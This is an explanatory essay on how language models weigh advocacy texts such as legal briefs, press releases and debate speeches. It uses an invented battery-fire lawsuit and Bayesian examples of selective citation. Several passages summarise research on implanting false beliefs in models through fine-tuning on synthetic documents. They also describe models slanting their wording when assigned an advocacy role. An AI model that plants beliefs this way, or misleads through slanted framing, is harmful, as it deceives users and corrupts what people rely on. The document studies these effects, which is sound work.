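# How Language Models Should Weigh Legal Briefs and Other Advocacy Texts

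## Advocacy texts and the two ways a model takes them in

An advocacy text is writing or speech whose author selects and frames material to help one side prevail. Legal briefs, press releases, campaign research files and debate speeches are examples. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, take in these texts in two ways. Developers train the models on huge collections of documents that include a good deal of advocacy, and users add more in their prompts, as when a tenant pastes in a landlord's court filing and asks what it means.

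Litigation filings are the most formal advocacy texts. A civil lawsuit in the United States opens with a complaint, in which the plaintiffs set out what they say the defendant did wrong. The defendant admits or denies each point in an answer, and both sides then file briefs arguing over the law and the evidence. A statement of fact in these papers is an allegation until a court or other neutral body accepts it, and it becomes a finding when a judge or jury accepts it after hearing the evidence. Lawyers owe courts some candor, but their job is to argue the client's case.

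A press release is an organization's account of its own news, sent out in the hope that reporters will repeat it. Opposition research is what a political campaign collects about a rival in order to damage them, and it can be accurate. In the 1820s, Andrew Jackson's opponents used his marriage records to suggest that he was an adulterer. They were right that he had married Rachel Robards in 1791, before her divorce was legal, but the dates didn't show that he had relied on her first husband's word that the divorce had gone through. Organizers of debate competitions often assign the sides, so a debate speech is weak evidence even of what the speaker thinks.

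Take an invented lawsuit, Harlow v. Denby Batteries. Dana Harlow's garage burned down while a Denby D4, a home battery pack, was charging inside it. Harlow sues, alleging that the D4's design causes fires. Four people then write or speak about it:

- Harlow's lawyer, in the complaint: "The D4's cells sit so close together that one overheating cell ignites the next, and this defect caused the fire that destroyed Plaintiff's garage."
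- Denby's lawyer, in the answer: "Denby admits that a D4 was present in the garage, and denies that its design is defective or that it caused the fire."
- Denby's press officer, in a release: "The D4 passed every test at an independent safety laboratory, and more than 400,000 households rely on it."
- A student, in a debate on battery regulation: "Denby's battery burned down a family's garage, and we still have no safety standard for the things we charge while we sleep."

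The two lawyers contradict each other about the cause, so at least one of them is wrong, but the press officer contradicts no one. The student states Harlow's allegation as fact, and someone who heard only the speech would not know that a court had yet to rule.

### Misleading with true sentences

Suppose that everything in Denby's press release is true, but the laboratory tested only single cells, never the assembled pack, and Denby's service desk has logged 31 reports of packs overheating. The release is then badly misleading, yet the press officer has not lied, at least on the traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008). On that definition, a liar makes a statement to someone else, believes it is false, and intends the other person to believe it. Leaving out the 31 reports is not a statement. Some writers count any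 deliberate deception as lying, including silence, but it is still useful to distinguish lies from misleading omissions. Harlow's lawyer has not lied either if the complaint is wrong about the cause but the lawyer sincerely believes it, so a reader who could detect every lie would still form false beliefs in this case.

A writer can mislead passively, by omitting facts, or actively, by paltering. Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017), in *Artful Paltering*, define this as using truthful statements to convey a misleading impression. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. She answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but she went on a date with him the night before. "Passed every test" misleads in the same way, by suggesting that somebody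 tested the pack.

Language models also do this when someone gives them a side. In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) gave 12 model configurations 160 scenarios, each with three facts in favor of a decision and three against. Each model wrote one summary under neutral instructions and another in an institutional role with a goal, such as raising enrollment. The models rarely dropped the unfavorable facts. The gap between favorable and unfavorable coverage moved by at most about three percentage points, whereas omitting a single fact would have moved it by 33. When given the role, the models put favorable facts earlier and changed the wording, as when a maximum cost of $8,900 became "just $8,900". Wording shifted more than any other measure in all 12 configurations.

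That result probably understates omission in real advocacy. A summary that leaves out one of six facts is noticeably short, but a legal team choosing from thousands of documents can omit nearly all of them without anyone noticing. Still, the result means that a reader who checks only for missing facts will miss much of the slant.

### What next-word training rewards

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of one) that might come next. In pretraining, the first stage of its training, a program runs real documents through the model and compares each prediction with the token that actually followed. It then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make that token more probable. For each token, training pushes down the quantity

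−log p(next token | text so far)

which is zero if the model gave the right token a probability of 1, and grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Later stages, known together as post-training, turn this general predictor into an assistant. Anthropic's *Assistant axis* describes the step as picking one character from the enormous cast that the model has learned to simulate.

The formula has no term for truth. OpenAI's post *Why language models hallucinate* points out that the statements in pretraining data carry no true-or-false labels. When the complaint reads "this defect caused the fire", the model scores better the more probable it made the word "caused", whether or not the defect caused the fire. In Denby's answer, it likewise scores better the more probable it made "denies". The research paper behind the post, also titled *Why language models hallucinate*, argues that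 the training objective would lead to some errors even if the data contained none, and that realistic data may well lead to more.

Training on a brief does not necessarily make a model believe it. A model can get better at predicting Harlow's complaint by learning that the D4 causes fires, or by learning that plaintiffs' lawyers write this sort of thing about products they are suing over. Both lower the score on the complaint, but the second also helps with the next complaint and with Denby's denial, so a large and varied collection of documents ought to favor it. But the formula doesn't require this. If the collection holds forty retellings of Harlow's story and one copy of Denby's answer, learning that the D4 causes fires is a good way to predict most of the text. Only experiments can show which of the two a given model learns.

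### Two routes into a model

In-context reading means taking in a text from the prompt, with no change to the model's weights. Learning in the weights means taking in a text through training, so that it affects later answers even when the text is absent. *In-Context Iterative Policy Improvement for Dynamic Manipulation* (2025), a robotics paper, makes the same distinction between information stored in weights updated by training and information present only in the input. Researchers often use the related term "in-context learning" for learning a task from a few worked examples, but *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) notes that it covers much more, including learning an unfamiliar language from material in the prompt.

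When a paralegal pastes in Harlow's complaint and asks for a summary, the model reads the complaint in context. When a shopper asks a year later whether Denby batteries are safe and attaches nothing, the model answers from what it learned in training. The exception is if it searches the web, which would put documents back into the prompt.

A model may generalize differently from the same information depending on whether it learns it through fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of documents, or reads it in the prompt. Fine-tuned models sometimes fail at simple reversals. For example, a model that has learned who Denby's chief engineer is may be unable to say what job that person holds. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) compared the two routes with matched data and found that models could generalize more flexibly from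 the prompt, with some exceptions, including reversals that formed part of a larger body of knowledge.

Training can implant a false claim even when the documents carry a warning, which is worrying for advocacy texts. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, fine-tuned models on machine-written documents that asserted false claims. In one variant, every document opened with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make a language model believe something false. When asked whether such documents were trustworthy, models easily spotted the notice and recognized the contents as false. Training on the documents still implanted the claims, and the notice made little or no difference except for claims that flatly contradicted basic knowledge. The caption on a legal complaint is a much weaker warning than that notice. However, the standard recipe in these experiments used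 40,000 documents for a single claim, and very few lawsuits generate that many.

### What counts as a model's belief

Here, a model's belief means a claim that the model treats as true across differently worded questions and tasks. This definition applies whether or not the model has a mind. The term is useful only if the model's answers are consistent enough, which Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*.

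They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: patients who might have kidney disease, players who might be the villain in a game of hidden roles, and social science experiments whose results the model had to forecast. For every case they put 16 differently worded requests. Some asked for a probability, some for a decision, and some offered a bet at stated odds. They then supposed that one hidden number z, between 0 and 1, lay behind all 16 answers to a case. For a yes-or-no request j the supposition was

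logit Pr(yes to request j) = αⱼ + βⱼ · logit(z)

where logit(p) is log(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds. The constants α and β belong to the request and stay fixed from case to case. Since β is positive, a higher z always makes "yes" more likely. The test was to work out z from some of the answers and use it to predict the others, which would fail if the answers had nothing in common. For the most capable models it worked well. Predictions put pairs of outcomes in the right order roughly 80 to 95 percent of the time, against 50 for guessing. For weak models it worked much less well.

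Smolin and Wilder also asked whose belief z is. They had two models reason about a case several times and questioned them separately after each line of reasoning. About half of the variation in the stated probabilities was due to which line of reasoning the model had followed. So in addition to the beliefs in its weights, which persist across conversations, a model can have beliefs that depend on the contents of a single conversation. It could have one belief about Denby from training and form a different one after reading both sides' filings.

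In the best models, a single request for a probability captured over 90 percent of the predictive power of all the other answers together. But *Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) found that a model's apparent belief can depend heavily on how the question is asked. Tian and Rizoiu trained eight models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 for each country. Asked directly, the models preferred the false capital 96 to 100 percent of the time. The models also played a game in which they answered seven yes-or-no questions, and a fixed rule used only those answers to pick the capital from eight cards. The rule picked the false capital just 3 to 21 percent of the time. It tolerates one wrong answer, which explains some of the gap, but the smallest model also showed the gap on single questions.

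The opposite mismatch also occurred. In the smallest model, at half the dose, 63 games flipped from the right card to the false one, and 26 of them involved countries for which the model still preferred the true capital when asked directly. A correct answer to a direct question therefore did not show that the false training had had no effect.

These two results conflict less than they appear to. Smolin and Wilder's models were judging evidence in the prompt, while Tian and Rizoiu's were trained on a falsehood and were mostly much smaller. A single question may be a decent test of how a capable model judges a brief in its prompt but a poor test of what a model has learned from training on briefs. That is a guess, since the experiments differ in too many ways to compare directly. Either way, a serious test of what a model has learned in training needs tasks as well as questions, and Slocum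 and colleagues also try to argue the model out of the claim.

Tian and Rizoiu also ran a test on real posts that is close to the Harlow problem. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested 183 arsonists. The police had reported legal action against 183 people, 24 of whom were charged over fires they had allegedly lit on purpose. Arson arrests appeared as fact in 15 of 36 answers about the fires from models trained on the posts, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected versions and 1 of 36 after neutral text. The samples are small, and the three training runs varied a good deal. Still, the models often lost the number but kept the story of the arrests, and with it the posts' version of the legal relationship, which is the part that separates an allegation from a finding. The misleading wording produced that story even when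 the posts gave the correct figure of 24.

### Why a model cannot simply skip the briefs

Filtering advocacy out of the training data, or having an assistant refuse to rely on any document from an interested party, would discard a lot of useful evidence and argument. Harlow's complaint may come with a fire investigator's report and photographs of the pack. The lawsuit may force Denby to release internal emails that no journalist would have seen. In its answer, Denby admits that a D4 was in the garage, which it had little reason to volunteer if it were false. And the quality of an argument about how heat spreads between closely packed cells depends on its physics, regardless of who pays the person making it.

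Whichever way a model takes in the complaint, it should therefore learn that Harlow blames the spacing of the cells, what evidence Harlow offers for this, and that Denby denies it. The model should count the investigator's measurements toward an answer about battery fires, with some allowance for who chose to attach them. It should treat "this defect caused the fire" as Harlow's claim until a court or evidence from another source gives it reason to do otherwise.

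## What the rules of each genre let a reader infer

How far a reader can rely on a statement depends partly on what its author stood to lose by getting it wrong. In a lawsuit, this varies from sentence to sentence. A deliberate lie in one line of a brief could end the lawyer's career, but the lawyer could face no consequences if the next line is quite mistaken.

### Allegations and denials

A lawyer must sign every complaint, answer and brief in a US federal court. Under Rule 11 of the *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure*, a lawyer who files one certifies that its factual claims "have evidentiary support", as far as the lawyer can tell after a reasonable inquiry. The lawyer may also include claims that will probably have support after more investigation, but must identify them, usually with the phrase "on information and belief". *The Deceptively Simple Rule 11 Signature Requirement* (Richmond,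 2025) describes Rule 11 as by far the most prominent of the civil rules under which federal judges sanction lawyers, but adds that lawyers often sign without considering what the signature means.

Support is a much lower standard than truth. The committee that revised the rule in 1993 explained that a party has enough support if its evidence would defeat a motion for summary judgment (a request that the judge decide the case without a trial), even if the party would later lose on the point. Harlow's lawyer could meet this standard with an expert who blames the cell spacing, and Denby's lawyer with an expert who blames the garage wiring. Both lawyers would have complied with Rule 11, even though at least one of them would be wrong.

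The penalties are also mild. An opponent who wants sanctions must serve the motion and then wait 21 days before filing it, and a lawyer who withdraws the claim in that time avoids the motion. Judges can impose sanctions on their own, but no sanction may go further than deterrence requires. A lawyer can withdraw a claim just by no longer arguing it, without editing the complaint, so a complaint in a court's public files or in a training set may still contain an allegation that its author gave up years ago.

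Judges sometimes punish careless allegations. In 1991 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld sanctions against Business Guides, a directory publisher that had accused a rival of copying ten entries that it said contained planted errors. A law clerk spent an hour phoning the businesses listed and found nothing wrong with nine of the ten entries. The rule did not yet include the 21-day grace period.

A reader can infer a little more from professional ethics rules. States adapt their rules from the American Bar Association's Model Rules, and Model Rule 3.1 forbids frivolous claims. The comments to the D.C. Bar's *Rule 3.1* explain that a claim isn't frivolous merely because the lawyer has not yet fully substantiated the facts or expects to lose. According to *Saber-rattling*, a chapter on legal ethics, a claim is frivolous only if it has so little basis in fact or law that no reasonable lawyer would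 have thought a court might accept it. Lawyers usually can't take a client's word for the facts, but *Questionable Claims* reports that the authorities do not often enforce the rule.

A US plaintiff does not normally have to swear to a complaint. In England and Wales, the claimant or the claimant's lawyer must sign a statement that the claimant believes the facts in the claim are true. Anyone who makes a false statement without honestly believing it risks proceedings for contempt of court. So an English claim is somewhat better evidence than a US complaint that the person suing believes the story, though it is still only one side's account.

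Defamation law does little to deter false statements in court. Nearly every state gives lawyers absolute protection for defamatory statements they make in a court case, as the *Overview of the Litigation Privilege* explains, provided the statements have some relation to the case. Even proof of malice does not defeat this privilege, and parties and witnesses have similar protection. In *Abraham v. Lancaster Community Hospital* (Woods, 1990), a California court applied the privilege to dismiss a man's suit over what a hospital had alleged about him in federal court. In a case before the New Jersey Courts, the privilege covered what a woman had written in her pleadings, but it didn't stop a later suit claiming that her whole case had been frivolous.

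The protection is less certain outside the courthouse. Pennsylvania's highest court held in *Bochetto v. Gibson* that the protection did not cover a lawyer who faxed a filed complaint to a reporter, but in another case, in 2011, the Maryland courts protected lawyers who had given pleadings to the press and commented on them. Reporters generally have a separate privilege for fair and accurate accounts of court papers. A reporter may therefore write a story that begins "according to the lawsuit" without checking the allegation, and forty such stories may all rest on the same allegation.

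A reader can infer from Harlow's complaint that Harlow blames the battery and that the lawyer probably has some evidence for this. Precise details, such as a serial number or a quoted email, deserve more weight than the general accusation because Denby can check them at once and a mistake would embarrass Harlow's lawyer.

Denials are usually even weaker evidence. Under Rule 11, a party should not deny an allegation it knows to be true, but it may deny one because it investigated and found no information, or because it doubts the only witness. So Denby can deny that its design is defective without having any evidence that the design is safe. In a criminal case, the defense may make the government prove everything, so a plea of not guilty is hardly any evidence of innocence.

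### Evidence, law and argument in a brief

Later in a case, lawyers have to support their statements of fact by citing the record, meaning the documents and testimony before the court. Denby's brief might read, "The fire started at the workbench (Investigator's Report, p. 7)." Model Rule 3.3 forbids lawyers from knowingly making false statements to a court, and breaking it can lead to suspension or disbarment. Harlow's lawyer also has the report, and has good reason to tell the court if page 7 doesn't support the sentence. A cited statement therefore deserves more weight than a bare allegation, even from a reader who can't open the cited document.

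Most of that weight comes from the exhibit itself. The comments to the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Rule 3.3 Candor Toward the Tribunal*, which follows the ABA's wording, explain that litigation papers ordinarily present the client's assertions, so the lawyer usually needs no personal knowledge of them. A witness who lies under oath, by contrast, risks prosecution for perjury. A lawyer who later learns that an important statement to the court was false has to correct it, although the D.C. Bar's *Rule 3.3* makes an exception where the correction would reveal a client's protected confidences.

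None of this forces Denby's lawyer to mention page 9, where the investigator might say that the battery could also have started the fire. The ethics rules generally leave the other side of the case to the opponent. But when the opponent is absent from a hearing, as with an application for an emergency order, the lawyer must disclose all the important facts, including the damaging ones. If Denby's lawyer asks for an emergency order without Harlow present and mentions no overheating complaints, that omission is some evidence that the lawyer knows of none, though it would mean very little in an ordinary brief.

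Lawyers have a stricter duty to disclose unfavorable law than unfavorable facts. They must tell the court about a legal decision that goes directly against their client if they know of it, it comes from the controlling jurisdiction, and the other side has missed it. The ABA Journal's *Lawyers have a duty to disclose adverse legal authority* traces the duty to a 1935 ethics opinion. The North Carolina State Bar limits it to authority that controls the particular court. The duty is hard to enforce because someone has to prove what the lawyer knew. That was easier in one Alaska case because the defense lawyer who left out a leading decision had also been the attorney in that decision.

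When a brief cites no controlling case against its own side, this is weak evidence that none exists. The brief's descriptions of the cases it does cite also need checking. *Persuasion Through Candor*, an article for appellate lawyers, says that lawyers misstate the law "with alarming frequency" by citing decisions that higher courts have reversed, quoting dissents without saying so, replacing important words with an ellipsis and overstating what a court decided. Decisions are public, so a model with search can check these descriptions more easily than it can check a brief's account of the events in dispute.

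Argument is what the lawyer says should follow from the facts and the law. Lawyers face no penalty for an unconvincing argument unless it is frivolous, and the Model Rules forbid them to give juries their personal opinion on who deserves to win. A lawyer's argument is therefore almost no evidence, merely by being made, that its conclusion is true or even that the lawyer believes it. The argument may still be excellent, and a reader can check by following its steps.

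### Admissions

"Denby admits that a D4 was present in the garage" is the most reliable statement in either side's opening papers. Denby would almost never admit that its battery was there if it wasn't, whereas it would deny a defect whether or not there was one, if the rules allowed it. The same statement from Harlow would be weaker evidence, because Harlow needs it to be true to win.

The law also gives admissions special force. A fact that a party admits in its answer normally binds that party for the rest of the case, and the other side no longer has to prove it. Outside the pleadings, the Federal Rules of Evidence let a party use an opponent's own statements against them, though the rules exclude most other out-of-court statements offered to prove what they assert. Harlow could use Denby's press release against Denby, but Denby generally couldn't use it to prove that the D4 is safe.

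Some apparent concessions are much weaker. A lawyer who writes "Even if the spacing were a defect, Harlow ignored the manual" is only assuming the defect for the sake of argument and concedes nothing. A party may also admit something because it helps. If Denby admits that it sold the battery eleven years ago, it may be preparing to argue that Harlow sued too late. Lawyers also give up small points to appear candid about large ones. And under the federal rules, a defendant who answers a complaint but fails to deny an allegation generally admits it, so some admissions are only oversights. Before giving a concession extra weight, a reader has to ask whether the party understood what it was conceding and whether the concession hurt it.

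### Findings, and rulings that look like findings

Judges and juries have no stake in the outcome, and they hear both sides before they make findings. If a judge makes a clear factual error after a trial, an appeals court can overturn the finding. A finding therefore deserves more weight than anything the parties assert, although judges and juries see only the evidence that the parties offer and the rules allow. In most civil cases the plaintiff has to show that a claim is more likely than not. A verdict for Denby might mean only that Harlow did not meet that standard, so it would not show that the battery was safe.

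Many rulings contain no findings of fact. Dyer's *A Genuine Ground in Summary Judgment for Rule 11* identifies two ways federal courts can evaluate the truth of allegations before trial, Rule 11 and summary judgment. When a defendant instead asks for dismissal because the complaint has no basis in law, a federal judge assumes that its factual allegations are true. The judge may state this assumption once in the opinion and then tell the plaintiff's story in plain declarative sentences. To someone who reads only the middle of the opinion, the judge will seem to be stating that closely packed cells burned down Harlow's garage.

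Harlow could also win a judgment without any evidence about the fire if Denby never answered the complaint. Under the *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure* (LexisNexis edition, 2025), the summons that comes with a complaint warns that failing to respond will result in a default judgment for what the plaintiff demands. A settlement would also leave the cause of the fire undecided.

The doctrine of judicial notice gives judges a good way to handle filings from other cases. It lets them accept a fact without proof if nobody could reasonably dispute it. A judge in another lawsuit could accept that Harlow filed a complaint alleging a design defect, but not that the defect exists. A language model could likewise store the complaint as a record of what Harlow alleged.

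### Press releases

The penalties for a misleading press release depend on who issues it and who relies on it. If Denby's shares trade on a US stock exchange, a federal securities rule, Rule 10b-5, forbids it to mislead investors with false statements or half-truths about important facts. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the rule's ban on misleading omissions covers half-truths but not pure silence. Denby might therefore avoid liability under the rule if it never mentioned safety, but "passed every test" could be a half-truth if it leaves out 31 reports of overheating. Investors who sued would also have to show, among other things, that Denby misled them knowingly or recklessly. Courts tend to dismiss vague praise as puffery, so the 400,000-household figure deserves more trust than a phrase such as "industry-leading safety".

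University press officers rarely face anything like this, and researchers have measured how much they exaggerate. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 health-related releases, issued by 20 leading UK universities in 2011, with the journal articles behind them and the 668 news stories that covered them. The researchers looked for stronger advice than the article gave, stronger causal claims from correlational studies, and claims about people based on animals, cells or simulations. For example, if an article found that wine drinkers had more cancer, a release that said wine causes cancer was exaggerating.

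Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019), in *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, repeated the study with 348 releases from 2014 and 2015. Each news column in the table gives the share of stories that exaggerated when the release did, then the share that exaggerated when it did not.

| Exaggeration | Releases, 2011 | Releases, 2014–15 | News, 2011 | News, 2014–15 |
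|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 40% | 51% | 58% / 17% | 49% / 60% |
| Cause from correlation | 33% | 27% | 81% / 18% | 82% / 16% |
| Non-human study to humans | 36% | 21% | 86% / 10% | 72% / 9% |

The link between exaggeration in press releases and in news held up for the other two kinds of exaggeration, but disappeared for advice. Bratton and colleagues suspect that they defined exaggerated advice poorly. Their definition counted a warning not to overindulge in chocolate as exaggeration if a press officer had added it, even though it made the message more cautious. Animal claims may have declined because UK institutions agreed to be more open about animal research.

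Both studies are observational, so they don't prove that the releases caused the exaggerated news. For causal claims, though, the pattern is strong and has appeared in several samples, so a release and the stories based on it are not independent sources. If five newspapers report that wine causes cancer, all five may have taken the word "causes" from the same press release.

Exaggeration didn't clearly help the universities get coverage in either study, but Schat and colleagues found that, among 129 Dutch releases, newspapers were 1.5 times as likely to pick up exaggerated ones. Exaggeration rates can also change. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020), in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, used a stricter definition and found overstated causal claims in 28 percent of releases from early 2014 and 13 percent from early 2015, just after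 the first study came out. They caution that the drop could be natural fluctuation. They also estimated that 40 percent of the journal articles based on correlations already made causal claims, so a release that matches its article can still be wrong.

### Opposition research and competitive debate

Campaign researchers expect reporters and the rival's staff to check their files, so good researchers attach documents. Defamation law is a weaker check in the United States, because a politician who sues must prove that the author knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored that possibility. If a file gives the roll-call number for a state senator's March vote against a battery safety bill, a reader can be confident that the vote happened. But the researcher would have no reason to include a May vote for a stricter bill, so the file is poor evidence that the senator opposes battery regulation.

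A reader has to disregard a competitive debater's apparent conviction, because the debater's side may be assigned. At the world university championships, teams learn the topic and their side about 15 minutes before they start. Judges can penalize weak arguments, and in some American formats a team can lose the round for inventing a quotation, so a quotation with a full citation is worth following up. An unsourced fact in a fast speech deserves little weight, since the other team may not have had the time or means to check it.

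### Harlow's lawsuit, sentence by sentence

Suppose that Harlow v. Denby Batteries goes to trial and Harlow wins. The table ranks eight statements from the court file, most of them new, by how much a reader should rely on each for the fact it asserts.

| Statement | Type | What a reader may infer |
|---|---|---|
| "The Court finds that the spacing of the cells caused the fire." | Finding after trial | The cause is probably right, and new evidence could still change this |
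| "Denby admits that a D4 was present in the garage." | Admission | The battery was there |
| "The fire started at the workbench (Investigator's Report, p. 7)." | Citation to the record | The report probably contains this, perhaps with qualifications |
| "No controlling decision holds a manufacturer liable for cell spacing." | Statement of law | Probably true if Harlow's lawyer cites none, and easy to check |
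| "This defect caused the fire." | Allegation | Harlow blames the battery and probably has some evidence |
| "On information and belief, Denby knew of earlier fires." | Flagged allegation | Harlow suspects this and may not have evidence yet |
| "Denby denies that its design is defective." | Denial | Denby contests the point |
| "A sensible owner would have charged the battery outdoors." | Argument | Nothing beyond the reasons that Denby gives |

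The order is a rule of thumb. Denby's admission that the battery was in the garage is at least as good as a finding on that simple question, because Denby knew it would help Harlow. A citation to a sworn statement by Denby's own engineer that the cells were too close together could outrank the other citation and come close to a finding.

A model that applied a single trust score to legal filings would treat all the parties' statements here alike. With a low score, it would discount the statement that the battery was in the garage, which both sides accept. With a high score, it would treat as true both that the defect caused the fire and that there was no defect. Scoring each author separately would do little better, since Denby's lawyer wrote both the admission and the denial.

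The same goes for the other genres. In the 2011 sample, about two-thirds of the university releases did not exaggerate their main causal claim, so discounting all the releases equally would trust those too little and the rest too much. The student's speech about Denby contains two different kinds of claim. It repeats Harlow's allegation that the battery burned down a garage without calling it an allegation, but anyone can check in the regulations whether a safety standard exists.

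## How a careful reasoner updates on selected evidence

The rules of a genre tell a reader what an author risks by writing something false. How far a set of true statements should move the reader is a separate problem, because it depends on what the author would have written if the facts had been different. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, handles this directly:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(message | claim true) / P(message | claim false)

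Odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so 75 percent means odds of 3. The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. With an advocacy text, the message is the author's whole choice of what to include, and the reader has to compute both probabilities in that ratio based on how the author makes that choice. If Denby's press officer would have sent the same release whether or not the D4 was safe, the ratio is 1, and the release should not change anyone's mind about the D4's safety, even if every word in it is true.

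### Ten inspection reports

Suppose that ten engineers have each inspected a D4 and written a report favoring either Harlow or Denby. Each report has a 0.7 chance of favoring Harlow if the design is defective and a 0.4 chance if it isn't. In either case, the reports are independent of one another. Both lawyers have all ten reports. The reader knows that ten exist and starts out thinking that a defect is 50 percent likely, so the prior odds are 1. Harlow's lawyer then files a brief that cites three reports, all favorable to Harlow.

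A reader who ignores selection treats the three as if someone had drawn them at random:

(0.7 / 0.4)³ = 5.36, and 5.36 / 6.36 = 84%

Now suppose the court lets each side cite only three reports. Harlow's lawyer can write this brief whenever at least three of the ten are favorable. The chance that exactly k are favorable is

C(10, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)¹⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to pick k reports from ten, and p is 0.7 or 0.4. Adding up the results for k = 0, 1 and 2 gives the chance that the lawyer would fall short, which is 0.002 with a defect and 0.167 without one. Subtracting each from 1 gives

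0.998 / 0.833 = 1.20, and 1.20 / 2.20 = 55%

Even if the battery had no defect, Harlow's lawyer could have written the same brief five times out of six, so the reader learns very little from it.

If there is no limit and the lawyer would have cited every favorable report, three citations mean that exactly three reports favor Harlow and the other seven favor Denby:

(120 × 0.7³ × 0.3⁷) / (120 × 0.4³ × 0.6⁷) = 0.0090 / 0.2150 = 0.042, and 0.042 / 1.042 = 4%

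Each cited report multiplies the odds by 1.75, but each missing one halves them, and there are seven missing ones.

Finally, suppose that Denby files a brief too, that each side may cite three reports, and that both sides fill their quota. Between three and seven of the ten must then favor Harlow. Adding up the chances for k = 3 to 7 gives

0.616 / 0.820 = 0.75, and 0.75 / 1.75 = 43%

The result is below 50 percent because Denby's full quota is more surprising than Harlow's. Denby would have had fewer than three favorable reports 38 percent of the time if the design were defective, while Harlow would have had fewer than three only 17 percent of the time if it were sound.

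The same three citations can justify anything from 4 to 84 percent, depending on the author's policy, so a reader who doesn't know the policy has to average over the possibilities. If the three-report limit and the cite-everything policy seem equally likely beforehand, the answer is 49 percent, well above the midpoint of the 55 percent for the limit and the 4 percent for citing everything. The answer is closer to 55 because a limit of three would usually produce exactly three citations, which would be fairly unusual without a limit, so seeing three makes the limit more likely.

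### When weak evidence backfires

Under the cite-everything policy, Harlow's lawyer made a defect look less likely by citing evidence for it. Five favorable reports would also have lowered the reader's probability of a defect, to 34 percent, while six would have raised it to 64 percent. Psychologists call this drop in belief after favorable evidence the weak evidence effect. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2021) gives a courtroom example in which a prosecutor calls a single witness with circumstantial evidence, and a juror becomes more inclined to think the defendant innocent.

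Barnett and colleagues model a listener who applies Bayes' rule to a speaker's choice of what to say. The speaker tends to choose statements that score high on

U = ln P(true state | statement) + β · ln P(speaker's goal | statement)

Both probabilities belong to an imagined naive listener who takes statements at face value. The first term rewards the speaker for giving that listener accurate beliefs, and the second for making the listener believe what the speaker wants. The number β is the strength of the persuasive motive. At β = 0 the speaker has no agenda, and the real listener can take the evidence at face value too. As β grows, the real listener expects the speaker to present the strongest evidence available, so weak evidence implies that nothing stronger exists.

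An experiment tested this with a game called the Stick Contest. A judge has to decide whether the average length of five hidden sticks, each between one and nine inches long, is above or below five inches. Two contestants can see all the sticks, and each shows the judge one. One contestant earns a reward if the judge says "longer", and the other if the judge says "shorter". The judge knows these rules, including what each contestant is rewarded for. Before taking the role of judge, each of the 723 participants looked at a sample set of sticks and said which one each contestant would show.

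About two-thirds of the participants (485) expected contestants to show their strongest stick. Weak evidence, such as a six-inch stick from the contestant arguing for "longer", backfired with this group. Their average rating after seeing it was 34.7 on a scale where 50 is neutral and higher ratings favor the contestant's side. The other 238 participants expected contestants to show something weaker, and their average was 50.1.

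Even the suspicious group adjusted much less than a strict calculation would justify. If stick lengths from one to nine whole inches are equally likely, a six-inch stick picked at random makes "longer" about 54 percent likely. If that stick is the longest of the five, "longer" is only about 3 percent likely. An average of 34.7 is consistent with people who think the contestant probably showed the best stick but aren't sure, or who lower their estimates without calculating by how much.

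The difference between the two groups is the best evidence for the social model. Rival explanations, in which people mark down any evidence below some minimum strength, do not explain why a person's reaction would depend on which stick they expected to see. A direct statistical comparison also favored the social model, but its lead over the best rival was small compared with the uncertainty in either score. The experiment measured expectations rather than assigning them, so a third trait, such as inattention, could have influenced both answers.

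Judges in the game knew exactly how strong the evidence could have been, but readers of legal briefs usually don't. If no engineer had ever inspected a D4, readers could infer little about the battery from a thin brief. Harlow's lawyer might also have a devastating document that the court's evidence rules exclude. Barnett and colleagues add that a speaker who hopes to pass as neutral may hold back the strongest argument on purpose. Weak evidence should therefore count against an advocate only to the extent that stronger evidence would probably have existed and the advocate could and would have used it.

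Suspicion can also slow learning. *A Computational Account of Epistemic Vigilance* (Fang, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) simulates listeners who hear only true but selective statements, such as a drug-company researcher's report that some patients improved, which omits that most did not. Credulous listeners learned quickly from cooperative speakers but were easily misled by persuasive ones. Vigilant listeners came closer to the truth even when the speaker cared only about persuading them, but they needed more statements to get there. People are not always this vigilant. In *When a helpful bias is unhelpful*, Alister, Ransom and Perfors (2026) had learners guess the size and position of a rectangle from clues supplied by four types of informant, and they report limits in how people reason about random and deliberately misleading clues.

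### Weighing a speaker's motives

The contestants in the stick game had to show real sticks. Often a speaker offers only a recommendation, and the listener has to judge it by what the speaker wants. Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths (2024), in *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication*, give a formula for this. They suppose that a speaker values the listener's action at

λ · (listener's reward) + (1 − λ) · (speaker's own reward)

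where λ runs from 0 for pure selfishness to 1 for pure altruism. The speaker says whatever is likely to lead a naive listener to act in a way that scores well on this sum. A vigilant listener knows this and works backward from the recommendation to the reward that the action would probably bring.

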